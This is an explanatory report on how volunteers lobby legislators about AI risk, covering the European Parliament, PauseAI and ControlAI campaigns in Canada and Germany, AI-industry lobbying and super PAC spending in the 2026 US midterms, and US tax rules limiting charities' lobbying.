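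In the summer of 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop their own government's cuts to disability benefits. Ministers made concessions, then dropped the main cut on the day of the vote. Many MPs had heard from frightened constituents, but charities and unions were also campaigning, and many of the rebels personally disliked the cuts, so the constituents' influence can't be isolated. The case shows that a party can change a fixed position if enough of its MPs object before the vote.

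Labour won a majority of more than 150 in 2024, so more than 80 of its MPs would have had to switch sides to defeat it. AI campaigns aren't close to that number, and ControlAI's 46 or so MPs come from several parties. For now, a constituent whose MP sits on the government's side is more likely to persuade them to ask a question, write to a minister or give a speech than to vote against the government. If the MP agrees, the constituent can ask them to bring in a colleague from their party, since a minister has more reason to worry about a growing group than about one persistent backbencher.

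## Brussels and other parliaments

Germany, like most EU countries, elects its members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from one nationwide constituency, so a volunteer in Berlin has 96 MEPs, while a British volunteer has one MP. Each German MEP represents more than 80 million people and can assume that a colleague will answer a volunteer's email.

### Lists and individual voters

Every EU country elects its MEPs by proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. Germany, France and Spain use closed lists, where voters choose a party and the party ranks its candidates in advance. In 2024 a German seat took about 400,000 votes. A candidate at the top of a large party's list is safe whatever a few constituents think, and one further down has more to gain from pleasing the party than from pleasing them. Other countries let voters choose between candidates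 of the same party, including Finland, which is a single constituency, and Ireland, which has three.

*Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote* (1995), by the political scientists John Carey and Matthew Shugart, explains why this matters. As the number of seats in a constituency rises, a candidate's own reputation counts for less under a closed list but for more when voters pick individuals, because each candidate then has to stand out from more rivals in the same party. On this account, a volunteer's support is more useful to an Irish or Finnish MEP, whom voters pick individually, than to a German MEP elected from a closed list.

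The research mostly supports this. In *Representing Europe's Citizens?* (2007), David Farrell and Roger Scully found from surveys of MEPs that those whom voters chose by name gave more weight to individual constituents than those elected from closed lists. But the surveys rely on MEPs' own accounts, and Irish politicians might look after constituents under any voting system.

Some members of Germany's Bundestag win a local district and others enter from a party list, so researchers can compare the two groups within one country. Thomas Stratmann and Martin Baur (2002) found that district members tended to join committees where they could help their area, while list members tended to join ones that served their party's supporters more widely. Many German candidates stand both ways, which blurs the difference, and the study looked at committee membership, not at how members respond to constituents.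 None of this research tested whether visits change how members vote.

Politicians elected from party lists can still respond to the public, as Belgian politicians did in the televised experiment when protests were large and united. Politicians can also be close to voters under proportional representation. In Canberra's assembly, voters rank individual candidates in districts with five seats each, and PauseAI Australia reports a January 2026 meeting about AI risks with one of its members, Deborah Morris.

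### What an MEP can do about AI

MEPs can't introduce laws, so a volunteer can't ask one to cosponsor a bill. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. Parliament then amends the proposal and negotiates the final text with the Council, where ministers from national governments sit. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and so can a million citizens who sign a European Citizens' Initiative, but the Commission can refuse both.

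MEPs have even less influence over a treaty. The Commission recommends opening negotiations, the Council authorises them, and Parliament normally votes only once there is an agreement to approve.

Lists and the division of powers affect each of the five premises in the argument for constituent meetings.

| Premise | In the European Parliament |
|---|---|
| Legislators want to be re-elected | True, but on a closed list this depends heavily on where the party ranks them |
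| They are unsure what their voters think about AI | Probably true, since "their voters" may be a whole country |
| Few voters visit | Probably true, since Brussels is a long way from most of them |
| A visit changes what the office believes about voters | Weaker. Five people from Berlin say little about opinion across Germany |
| That belief changes what the legislator does | Weaker. The member can propose amendments, ask questions and vote, but national governments must also agree to a law |

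The MEP who told PauseAI that she couldn't act without public support would need to see more of it than a few visitors can show.

Volunteers can make up for some of this by choosing whom to approach. For each proposal, an MEP called the rapporteur drafts Parliament's position, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Parliament's online Legislative Observatory lists them. Colleagues often follow these members' advice on how to vote, so persuading one could matter more than persuading several others. A volunteer in Berlin should first check whether any of Germany's 96 MEPs has one of these roles, then look for members of the committee in charge.

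In March 2026, the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties were about to vote on changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to the Parliament's *The Week Ahead 16* (2026). The changes would delay some rules for high-risk systems. Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* reported that national governments had just agreed their own negotiating position. Anyone who objected to the delay therefore also had reason to contact a member of their national parliament, who could press the minister responsible.

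### What citizens' messages do

In early 2026, people who work in and around the European Parliament told an audience of open source software developers how its offices handle citizens' messages. A recurring topic was a proposed law under which messaging services would scan private messages for images of child abuse. Opponents of the proposal, which they call "chat control", had sent MEPs a great many emails. An MEP's assistant said these emails had strongly affected members from left to right.

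The assistant also said that some offices use filters to divert mass mailings, and that changing the subject line gets past them. The assistant's own office replies only to messages in the language of the member's constituency. Emails get overlooked, so it helps to write again politely after a week or ten days. The assistant found phone calls intrusive, but a former MEP recommended them. The office probably won't put the caller through to the member, but the request signals that the issue matters, and the caller may get a few minutes with an assistant.

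The former MEP said that a member who wants to be re-elected will pay attention to a thousand messages taking the same position. That fits a system where numbers across a country matter more than any one visitor. But a former parliamentary staffer said that personal emails had made far more difference, which is closer to what American staffers say about letters with identical wording. Both accounts could be true if volume gets an issue noticed and a personal message gets someone to think about it.

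These speakers had good reasons to encourage their audience, and the assistant thanked people there for having written. The emails' effect on the law is also hard to establish. They may have kept MEPs firm, but Parliament had already rejected indiscriminate scanning in 2023. The decisive resistance in autumn 2025 came from national governments in the Council, where the plan for compulsory scanning stalled in October after Germany refused to support it.

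Their advice on arguments is more useful to volunteers who want a halt to AI development. The former staffer explained that MEPs and their staff often know little about the subject of a law and look for a position between the extremes. If plenty of people already say that scanning violates a basic right, another visitor may achieve more by explaining that police couldn't cope with the false alarms. By the same reasoning, an office that has already heard about extinction several times might learn more from a volunteer who explains why a proposed safety test wouldn't work.

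European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, brought about 30 members, volunteers and partners to Brussels to campaign against facial recognition. The participants had requested meetings with MEPs from their own countries six to eight weeks beforehand. They spent two days learning how the EU works and practising how to make the subject personal, and met 75 MEPs within four days. The network's small Brussels team would normally need about a year to meet that many.

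The network's head of policy said the three-year campaign got what it wanted. Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places, but after negotiations with national governments, the final AI Act let police use it in some circumstances.

### PauseCon Brussels

PauseAI's own gathering in Brussels, from 21 to 23 February 2026, was mostly training. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, volunteer Didier Coeurnelle had the idea for the event after attending a similar conference in London and paid for it, and PauseAI UK organised it for the international federation. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* explains that the organisers moved it from December because several participants couldn't come just before Christmas. The new date also let them get Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher.

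The weekend's workshops covered campaign strategy, communications and community organising. On the Monday, participants went to a public conference inside the European Parliament. Russell warned that the world was heading towards a loss of control over AI. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked MEPs to support pausing the development of superintelligence. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, spoke about jobs.

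PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes four MEPs who took part:

- Ondřej Kolář, a Czech conservative, thanked Fournes for "sharing the worries I have" and warned that something terrible might happen if nobody regulated the pace of development.
- Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that political momentum was gathering towards a moratorium and proposed working with AI companies' chief executives on rules.
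- Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, called loss of control a real threat.
- Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's vice-presidents, wanted a global approach and thought the EU could still influence it.

The four MEPs came from three political groups, which is encouraging for a request this radical. But they are fewer than 1% of the 720 MEPs, and they had chosen to attend an event about the danger. PauseAI doesn't quote any of them promising to support a pause. Benifei also said that the International Monetary Fund expected AI to replace 60% of jobs in advanced economies. In 2024 the fund actually estimated that AI would affect about 60% of those jobs, and that roughly half of the affected jobs could benefit. Volunteers shouldn't repeat Benifei's version to an MEP's office.

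That afternoon about 100 people demonstrated on the square outside. PauseAI had invited anyone to join, including people who had not attended the training, and called on the EU to start negotiations for a global treaty. The Commission and national governments would have to act on that demand, though MEPs could support it.

Neither event was a constituent meeting, and PauseAI's programme for the three days had no slot for participants to meet their own MEPs. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that several participants met their MEPs afterwards, but not how many, which MEPs they met or what the MEPs did next. These later meetings are the only part of PauseCon Brussels that clearly resembles a lobby day, but they are also the least documented part.

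If PauseAI had allowed two more days and requested meetings in January, it could have copied the visit on facial recognition. The committee vote on the AI Act was less than a month away, so volunteers would have had a specific decision to discuss. Another possible request came from Benifei, who argued that the code of practice, which tells AI developers how to comply with parts of the Act, could also cover systems that companies use internally before release. PauseAI UK hoped to work with him on this. MEPs could help mainly by pressing the Commission, which oversees the code.

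On 12 November, Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that called for an international agreement on technologies that bear on global security (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The resolution isn't binding and was mainly about the use of AI in government. There is no evidence that PauseCon's volunteers influenced it.

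### Canada

Canada would suit constituent meetings better than Brussels does, because each of the 343 members of its House of Commons represents one district. But the documented lobbying on superintelligence there has come from paid staff. lgonza reports that one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI now gives a total of more than 120 in just over nine months, over a quarter of Canada's MPs and senators. Samuel Buteau, who leads the work and was previously a senior AI safety scientist at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026.

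Andrea Miotti (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti, Buteau, Connor Leahy and several allies from other organisations testified. In evidence published by the House of Commons of Canada, Leahy told the ethics committee that Canada should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its soil.

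Some of the committees were studying much broader subjects, however. The Canadian Senate's human rights committee was studying AI's effects on rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups (Senate of Canada, 2026). When Leahy appeared before the Senate's transport and communications committee in April, it was studying the opportunities and challenges of AI in information technology. Parliament would probably have studied these subjects without ControlAI. The briefings more plausibly helped get superintelligence onto the agenda and ControlAI's staff onto the witness list, which is still a good result for one employee.

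ControlAI also asks Canadian lawmakers to support an international ban on superintelligence. It lists 13 supporters, including Liberals, Conservatives and four senators. One supporter, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, who hold about twenty seats. Party discipline makes it hard for one constituent to win an MP's vote, but it can help a campaign that persuades the whole party.

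In Canada, counting the whole Bloc, ControlAI has around 30 supporters from more than 120 briefings, or about one in four. In Britain, nearly half of the politicians who hadn't already backed its campaign did so after a meeting. The Canadian statement goes further than the British one, which calls only for binding regulation, so the lower rate doesn't mean the Canadian briefings were worse.

Canadian constituents can use ControlAI's online tool to write to their MPs or join a local chapter. But the 160,000 messages in ControlAI's impact report went to American and British lawmakers, and there is no published count for Canada. The Canadian record therefore provides evidence of what a persistent expert can do, but very little about what volunteers can do.

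### Germany

Germany has both volunteers and professionals, and groups that regularly lobby the Bundestag have to join a public register. *PauseAI Germany* (2026), the group's entry in that register, records 101 members in January 2026 and names six people who lobby for it. The group reported no lobbying expenses and no paid lobbying staff for 2025. Its stated activities include contacting members of the Bundestag and MEPs, but the entry doesn't list meetings or show how often the group has made contact.

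ControlAI joined the register on 19 January 2026, nine days before PauseAI Germany (Bundestag, 2026). The Bundestag's entry *Amir Benjamin Balde* (2026) describes how ControlAI had also commissioned a freelance adviser to contact members, their staff and ministry officials. Miotti reported in March that ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined, with one staffer in each country, but gave no separate total for Germany.

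The German campaign was at an early stage in April. ControlAI's German statement listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. Its text, apparently adapted from the Canadian version, still said that Canada should negotiate the ban.

Lawmakers had raised the subject before either group registered. In July 2025, the German government answered written questions from the far-right AfD about AI systems that act autonomously and how the state oversees safety research (Bundesregierung, 2025). A similar question today would therefore be weak evidence of either group's influence.

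German volunteers can leave a clearer record through Abgeordnetenwatch, a website where anyone can put a public question to a member of the Bundestag or an MEP. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a guide to contacting representatives, explains that the question can be up to 200 characters, with another 1,000 for background. The answer is public, which helps with members elected from a list, who have little reason to worry about one voter in Berlin but may care how an answer looks to voters across the country. If a volunteer asks before a meeting, the answer also shows what the member thought beforehand.

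## Volunteers against paid industry lobbyists

A constituent gets half an hour to talk to a congressional staffer about AI. AI companies pay lobbyists to talk to the same staffer all year, and some of their investors and executives spend millions of dollars on elections.

### The size of the imbalance

American law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers eleven technology companies and their main trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies are the most relevant to AI.

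| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies had 324 lobbyists that quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Fortune (2026) counted 307 the previous quarter. Four years ago, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had none. But the figures overstate lobbying on AI, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on other subjects, such as children's online safety. Companies don't have to report their spending by subject.

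The newest reports cover July to September. Meta again spent the most of any large technology company, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 22% on the previous quarter. That implies an earlier total of about $6.1 million, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two watchdogs must count differently, perhaps because one adds the reports of outside lobbying firms, so the growth figure is more reliable than the total.

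Volunteer groups have far smaller budgets. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, or roughly $130,000, which the organisations in Issue One's total spend in about fourteen hours. Budgets don't count volunteers' unpaid time, but the gap is also large when measured in days of work. Sixty people lobbied for two days at PauseCon, a total of 120 days. If each of the 324 lobbyists spent one day a week on these six companies, they would work more than 4,000 days every quarter.

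Britain doesn't make companies publish what they spend on lobbying, but ministers have to publish records of their meetings. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. The science and technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

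The paper describes 530 meetings as a lower bound, because the count leaves out informal contact and meetings with ministers' political advisers. It also acknowledges that the comparison with ControlAI isn't like for like. ControlAI mostly approaches backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to publish. Its authors have close ties to ControlAI. The 530 meetings weren't all attempts to prevent regulation, since a minister may meet Google about a contract or a data centre. Even so, a ministry that hears from companies every day and almost never from safety campaigners probably knows the companies' objections much better than the campaigners' arguments.

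### What the money buys

A company with permanent staff in Washington can redirect its lobbying when decisions move to a different part of government. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a framework for AI legislation, which Congress would have to turn into law. According to Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026), lobbyists who had concentrated on the White House for more than a year said within a week that they would turn to lawmakers. Volunteers who have booked a lobby day months ahead can't change their plans that quickly.

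Companies can also pay lawyers to offer an office exact wording while a bill is under negotiation. Issue One accuses Meta of working behind the scenes to add a provision to a Senate bill on children's online safety that would have given the industry immunity from thousands of lawsuits. Most volunteers would hear of such a provision only after somebody published the text. Legislative assistants also need someone to explain how safety tests work, and the companies employ the people who run them. Their explanations may be accurate but leave out facts that would justify a stricter rule.

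A trip to Austin, Texas, in May 2026 combined several of these advantages. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a nonprofit attached to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides there for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The guests included lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force.

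Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill. It would require large AI developers to have independent safety audits twice a year, but would also stop states from making new AI rules for three years. The trade association praised it. The timing is weak evidence that the trip influenced the bill, because most of such a long draft must have existed before the trip. Accepting the trip also doesn't show that an office agrees with the hosts. Lieu, for example, later promoted the off-switch bill.

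The trip probably helped the industry mainly by giving it time with aides. Three eight-hour days with twelve aides is 288 hours of their time, as much as 576 half-hour meetings. Citizens' Climate Lobby needed about 1,500 volunteers to hold 528 meetings in June 2019, and it couldn't choose twelve aides who would all work on its bill.

Election spending can affect even legislators who never meet a lobbyist. It mostly goes through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that this spending can decide whether a new member supports a bill the donors oppose. A member might drop an AI bill just because attack advertisements seem likely. Election results can't reveal this influence, since the advertisements never have to run.

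### Whether the richer side wins

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that money matters less than these advantages suggest. The study started from 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. Leech and Pfaff describe it as the largest of its kind and the only one to select issues at random, whereas studies of lobbying often pick famous fights, which may be unusual. The original plan, set out in *Collaborative Research on Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 1999), was to choose about 100 lobbyists according to how often they lobbied and interview them about their work.

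The researchers followed the issues from 1999 to 2002, under one Democratic and one Republican president. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, they added up each group's members, budget, employees, hired lobbyists and spending on lobbying and campaigns, then recorded who got what they wanted. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

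Money can be a useful advantage even if it explains only 5% of the variation in campaigns' success. Suppose 40% of campaigns succeed. If dividing them into a richer half and a poorer half explained exactly 5% of the variation, the richer half would succeed 51% of the time and the poorer half 29%. So volunteers can conclude from the study that money doesn't settle the outcome, but not that it makes no difference.

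The study also covers only issues that somebody was already lobbying on. A Cato Institute review notes that money does secure "a place in the Washington game", and that the problems of the poor were absent from it. The risk of extinction from AI was similarly absent until a few years ago.

Baumgartner and colleagues' other main finding was a tremendous bias in favour of the status quo, which may be a bigger obstacle than the companies' budgets for volunteers who want a new law. A bill in Congress has to survive a committee, a vote in each chamber and the president's decision, and opponents can stop it at any of these four stages. If it has a 70% chance at each stage, it has a 24% chance of becoming law. If volunteers raised its chance at one stage to 80%, its overall chance would rise only to 27%. In September 2026, when alarm about AI was at its height, Republican senators blocked attempts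 to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The same bias helps volunteers when companies want a new law. Shaw reports that 38 states passed more than 100 AI bills in 2025, and the technology industry needs an act of Congress to override them. A volunteer who asks a representative to oppose that act is defending the status quo, and that request is much easier to grant than one for a treaty.

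Some later work gives money a larger role. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) draws on research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most established interest groups affected which policies the government adopted. To reconcile this with Baumgartner and colleagues' result, the article argues that total spending on the two sides of an issue tends to cancel out, while a few groups at the top keep their influence. That is plausible, though powerful groups may also avoid fights they expect to lose. Meta and Alphabet are more likely to belong to this top tier than OpenAI, which is new to Washington. Kalla and Broockman's experiment found that donors meet more senior people, but found no effect on cosponsorship.

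Lobbying can also be worth paying for even when its effect is too small for any study to detect. Suppose a licensing law would cost OpenAI $1 billion. At its spring rate, the company spends about $5 million a year on lobbying, and it would recover that amount if lobbying cut the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point.

### A vote in the district

Campaigners answer that constituents can vote for or against the legislator, which most company lobbyists can't do. A legislator needs votes to stay in office, and campaign money is useful mainly because it helps to win them. They conclude that a legislator who has to choose between a donor and a large number of angry voters will choose the voters.

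The argument depends on large numbers of voters, so five visitors matter only if the office thinks they speak for many others. Many of those others will vote for their usual party whatever it does about AI, and in a safe seat even a few thousand defectors wouldn't change the result. A super PAC can also reach far more voters than a lobby day can, by advertising on television across the district.

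Company lobbyists can also bring constituents, such as the manager of a local data centre or a few employees who live nearby. The experiment with imagined letters suggests that staffers would find them more representative than a citizens' group. Volunteers have an advantage over a Washington lobbyist because they can vote in the district, but the lobbyist's local allies can vote there too.

Candidates in 2026 appear to have thought voters cared about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements on the subject, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it. But Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using the message. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, so winning a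 campaign about electricity bills doesn't show a member that voters want a halt to superintelligence.

### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections were a rough test of money against voters. Leading the Future, the main industry-funded network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

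Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the industry's super PACs did badly while the safety groups "won big". Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety groups, but the industry's losses aren't in doubt. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage finds that the network also lost the two other competitive races it entered.

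The safety groups' success is more doubtful. This table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First (safety) | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican Public First supported. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Hashim agrees that AI doesn't seem to have decided most people's votes.

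Contests within one party are a better test, because the Democratic wave can't explain their results. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary. Public First outspent it, with about $15 million for Bores, but he lost. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation".

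Local ballot measures carry no party labels, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41. That is strong evidence of how people feel about data centres, which affect their bills and surroundings, but weak evidence of how they feel about the risk of extinction from AI.

The defeats could still make constituent meetings more useful. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less, which would give members who privately agreed with visitors but feared the advertisements less reason to hold back. Staffers should also be wary of any group that advertises its winning record. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC reported a success rate of about 92%, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races, along with all 74 where its candidate was the favourite. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election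 money on safe seats. It has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

### Companies and safety groups on both sides

Super PACs that wanted stricter treatment of AI companies had spent $44.4 million on the elections by 6 November, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, according to Gage. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong about the elections when he told the Project On Government Oversight in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors includes Anthropic's money, as do the lobbying totals, so neither measures opposition to safety rules.

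Companies can also be divided internally. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Brockman and his wife remain among Leading the Future's biggest donors. In September, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, according to Lau and colleagues. The trade association behind the Austin trip welcomed a bill that would have required audits but also blocked new state rules.

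These divisions help volunteers who want audits or safety tests, since they can tell a sceptical office that at least one leading company supports stricter rules. They should name the company and the rule, because a staffer who has just met Anthropic's lobbyists will know that AI companies disagree. The divisions are much less help to volunteers who want an international halt to superintelligence. Anthropic may want binding rules, but it is still building more capable systems, and a permanent ban would end a large part of its business.

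## Legal limits on lobbying by charities

American charities, unlike AI companies, can spend only a limited amount on lobbying. The limits apply to organisations, not to their volunteers. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, so constituents may visit a legislator as often as they like and ask for anything. But a charity that trains constituents, books their meetings and pays their train fares may have to count that spending as lobbying.

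Most American charities are exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and their donors can usually deduct what they give. In return, the charities have to limit their lobbying and stay out of election campaigns.

### Direct and grassroots lobbying

The Treasury regulations in *Public Charity Excise Taxes* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) define two types of lobbying. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or staffer that refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that does the same and also encourages people to act, for example by telling them to contact a legislator, giving them a legislator's phone number or naming undecided committee members.

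Grassroots lobbying covers a charity's appeal to the public to contact legislators, but not the constituents' visits themselves. An example of this kind of appeal is *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, a forum post about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. It opposes a provision in a budget bill and gives readers a script for calling their senators. If a charity paid to produce the post, the spending would count as grassroots lobbying, but a private person faces no limit on writing the same post.

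### The two tests

By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that there is no clear line for what counts as substantial and remarkably little guidance. The IRS, the US tax authority, considers the money a charity spends on lobbying and the time its employees and volunteers devote to it. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe tax on all its income, plus 5% of its lobbying spending. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%.

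In 1976 Congress added section 501(h) to the tax code, which lets charities choose another test that limits only what they spend on lobbying. A charity chooses this test by filing Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. Churches and private foundations can't choose it.

The limit depends on the charity's qualifying spending, roughly what it spends on its mission, including staff, overheads and the lobbying itself. Buying a building or hiring an outside fundraiser doesn't count. In one of the Treasury's examples, a charity that spends $580,000 has only $320,000 of qualifying spending.

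| Qualifying spending | Share the charity may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total reaches $1 million |

The law firm Venable's *Lobbying* (2026) gives the same $1 million maximum, which Congress has never adjusted for inflation. A charity with $1.2 million of qualifying spending may therefore spend this much on lobbying:

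0.20 × $500,000 + 0.15 × $500,000 + 0.10 × $200,000 = $195,000

Grassroots lobbying may account for at most a quarter of that, or $48,750. The charity could also spend the full $195,000 on direct lobbying.

If the charity goes over either limit, it pays a 25% tax on the larger of the two excesses. If it spends $215,000 on lobbying, including $60,000 on grassroots lobbying, it is $20,000 over the overall limit and $11,250 over the grassroots limit. It therefore owes 25% of $20,000, or $5,000.

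It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying normally exceeded 150% of either limit, measured over four years. In a Treasury example reproduced by FindLaw, a charity spends $420,000 on lobbying over four years when its limits total $355,000. It owes tax on the excess but keeps its exemption, because it spent less than $532,500, which is 150% of its limits.

The spending test suits charities that organise lobby days, because they spend nothing on volunteers' time. For an event the size of PauseCon, the IRS could count all the volunteers' days under the "no substantial part" test and none under the spending test.

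### Which requests count

A charity that has chosen the spending test can apply the Treasury's definitions to each request it makes or asks volunteers to make.

| Request | Lobbying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsor the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | It is a named bill |
| Pass a state law like New York's RAISE Act, when nobody has introduced one | Yes | A specific proposal counts before it becomes a bill |
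| Vote for a non-binding resolution in favour of a treaty | Yes | Resolutions are legislation |
| Hold a hearing on extinction risk | Usually not | A hearing doesn't introduce, amend, pass or defeat legislation |
| Hold a hearing to help a named bill pass | Yes | The request expresses a view on the bill |
| Publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction | No | The statement concerns no particular legislation |
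| Support a treaty that nobody is negotiating | Probably not | A treaty counts only once negotiations begin |
| Write to a federal agency about its proposed rules | No | An agency isn't a legislature |

The rule on treaties, in section 56.4911-2(d) of the regulations, matters most to volunteers who want an international halt. A treaty that needs the Senate's approval counts as legislation once the President's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries. Until then, a charity can probably urge senators to support the idea without using its lobbying allowance. If talks began, the same request would count against the allowance. The rule does not cover an agreement that the President could make without the Senate, so the volunteers' argument at PauseCon over the terms "treaty" and "multilateral agreement" has some legal importance. But a charity that asked Congress for a law to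 carry out either kind of agreement would be lobbying.

Bringing up a bill can make much more of a conversation count as lobbying. The Treasury gives the example of a three-page mailing that spends two pages describing a shortage of child care and the third asking readers to support a child care bill. All three pages count, because the first two give the background to the bill. By the same reasoning, if a charity's employee spends 25 minutes explaining the dangers of AI and five asking for a vote on the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the charity should probably count the whole half hour. A separate meeting about the treaty would not count.

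Some research and advice doesn't count as lobbying. A charity can give legislators a study that supports a bill if the study covers the facts fully and fairly, doesn't directly urge anyone to act, and is available to more than one side's supporters. A one-page handout with a request for action wouldn't qualify. A charity can also give technical advice on a bill if a committee requests it in writing. A request from one senator's staffer isn't enough, so answering it may still be lobbying.

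### Training sessions and travel grants

In another Treasury example, a charity trains unpaid volunteers to collect signatures door to door for a petition supporting a bill. The volunteers' own costs don't count as the charity's lobbying, but the charity's costs for recruiting and training them count as grassroots lobbying. The cost of a public workshop that teaches strangers to ask for the AI Risk Evaluation Act would probably count as grassroots lobbying too, but the cost of a workshop on how to book a meeting, with no mention of legislation, would not.

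When a charity trains its own members and urges them to contact their legislators about a bill that directly concerns the charity and its members, the cost counts as direct lobbying, which has a higher limit than grassroots lobbying. Anyone who gives the charity more than a nominal amount of money or time is a member. A volunteer who has run a local group for a year should qualify, but someone who has just seen an advertisement for the workshop probably doesn't. If the charity also tells its members to get their neighbours to call Congress, the session becomes grassroots lobbying.

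A charity doesn't have to count a fare as lobbying spending if volunteers pay it themselves, though the volunteers can't deduct it from their taxes. If the charity reimburses them, it must record the part that paid for direct lobbying, just as it would for an employee. If it pays $400 for a volunteer to spend two days at general talks on AI and two days asking offices to support a bill, counting $200 seems defensible, though the regulations contain no example of a lobby day. If the volunteer only asked for a treaty that nobody was negotiating, the charity probably wouldn't have to count anything.

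### Groups that can lobby without limit

A campaign can avoid the spending limits by becoming a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. These groups may lobby as much as they like and may campaign in elections if electioneering isn't their primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2024). But donors generally can't deduct their donations.

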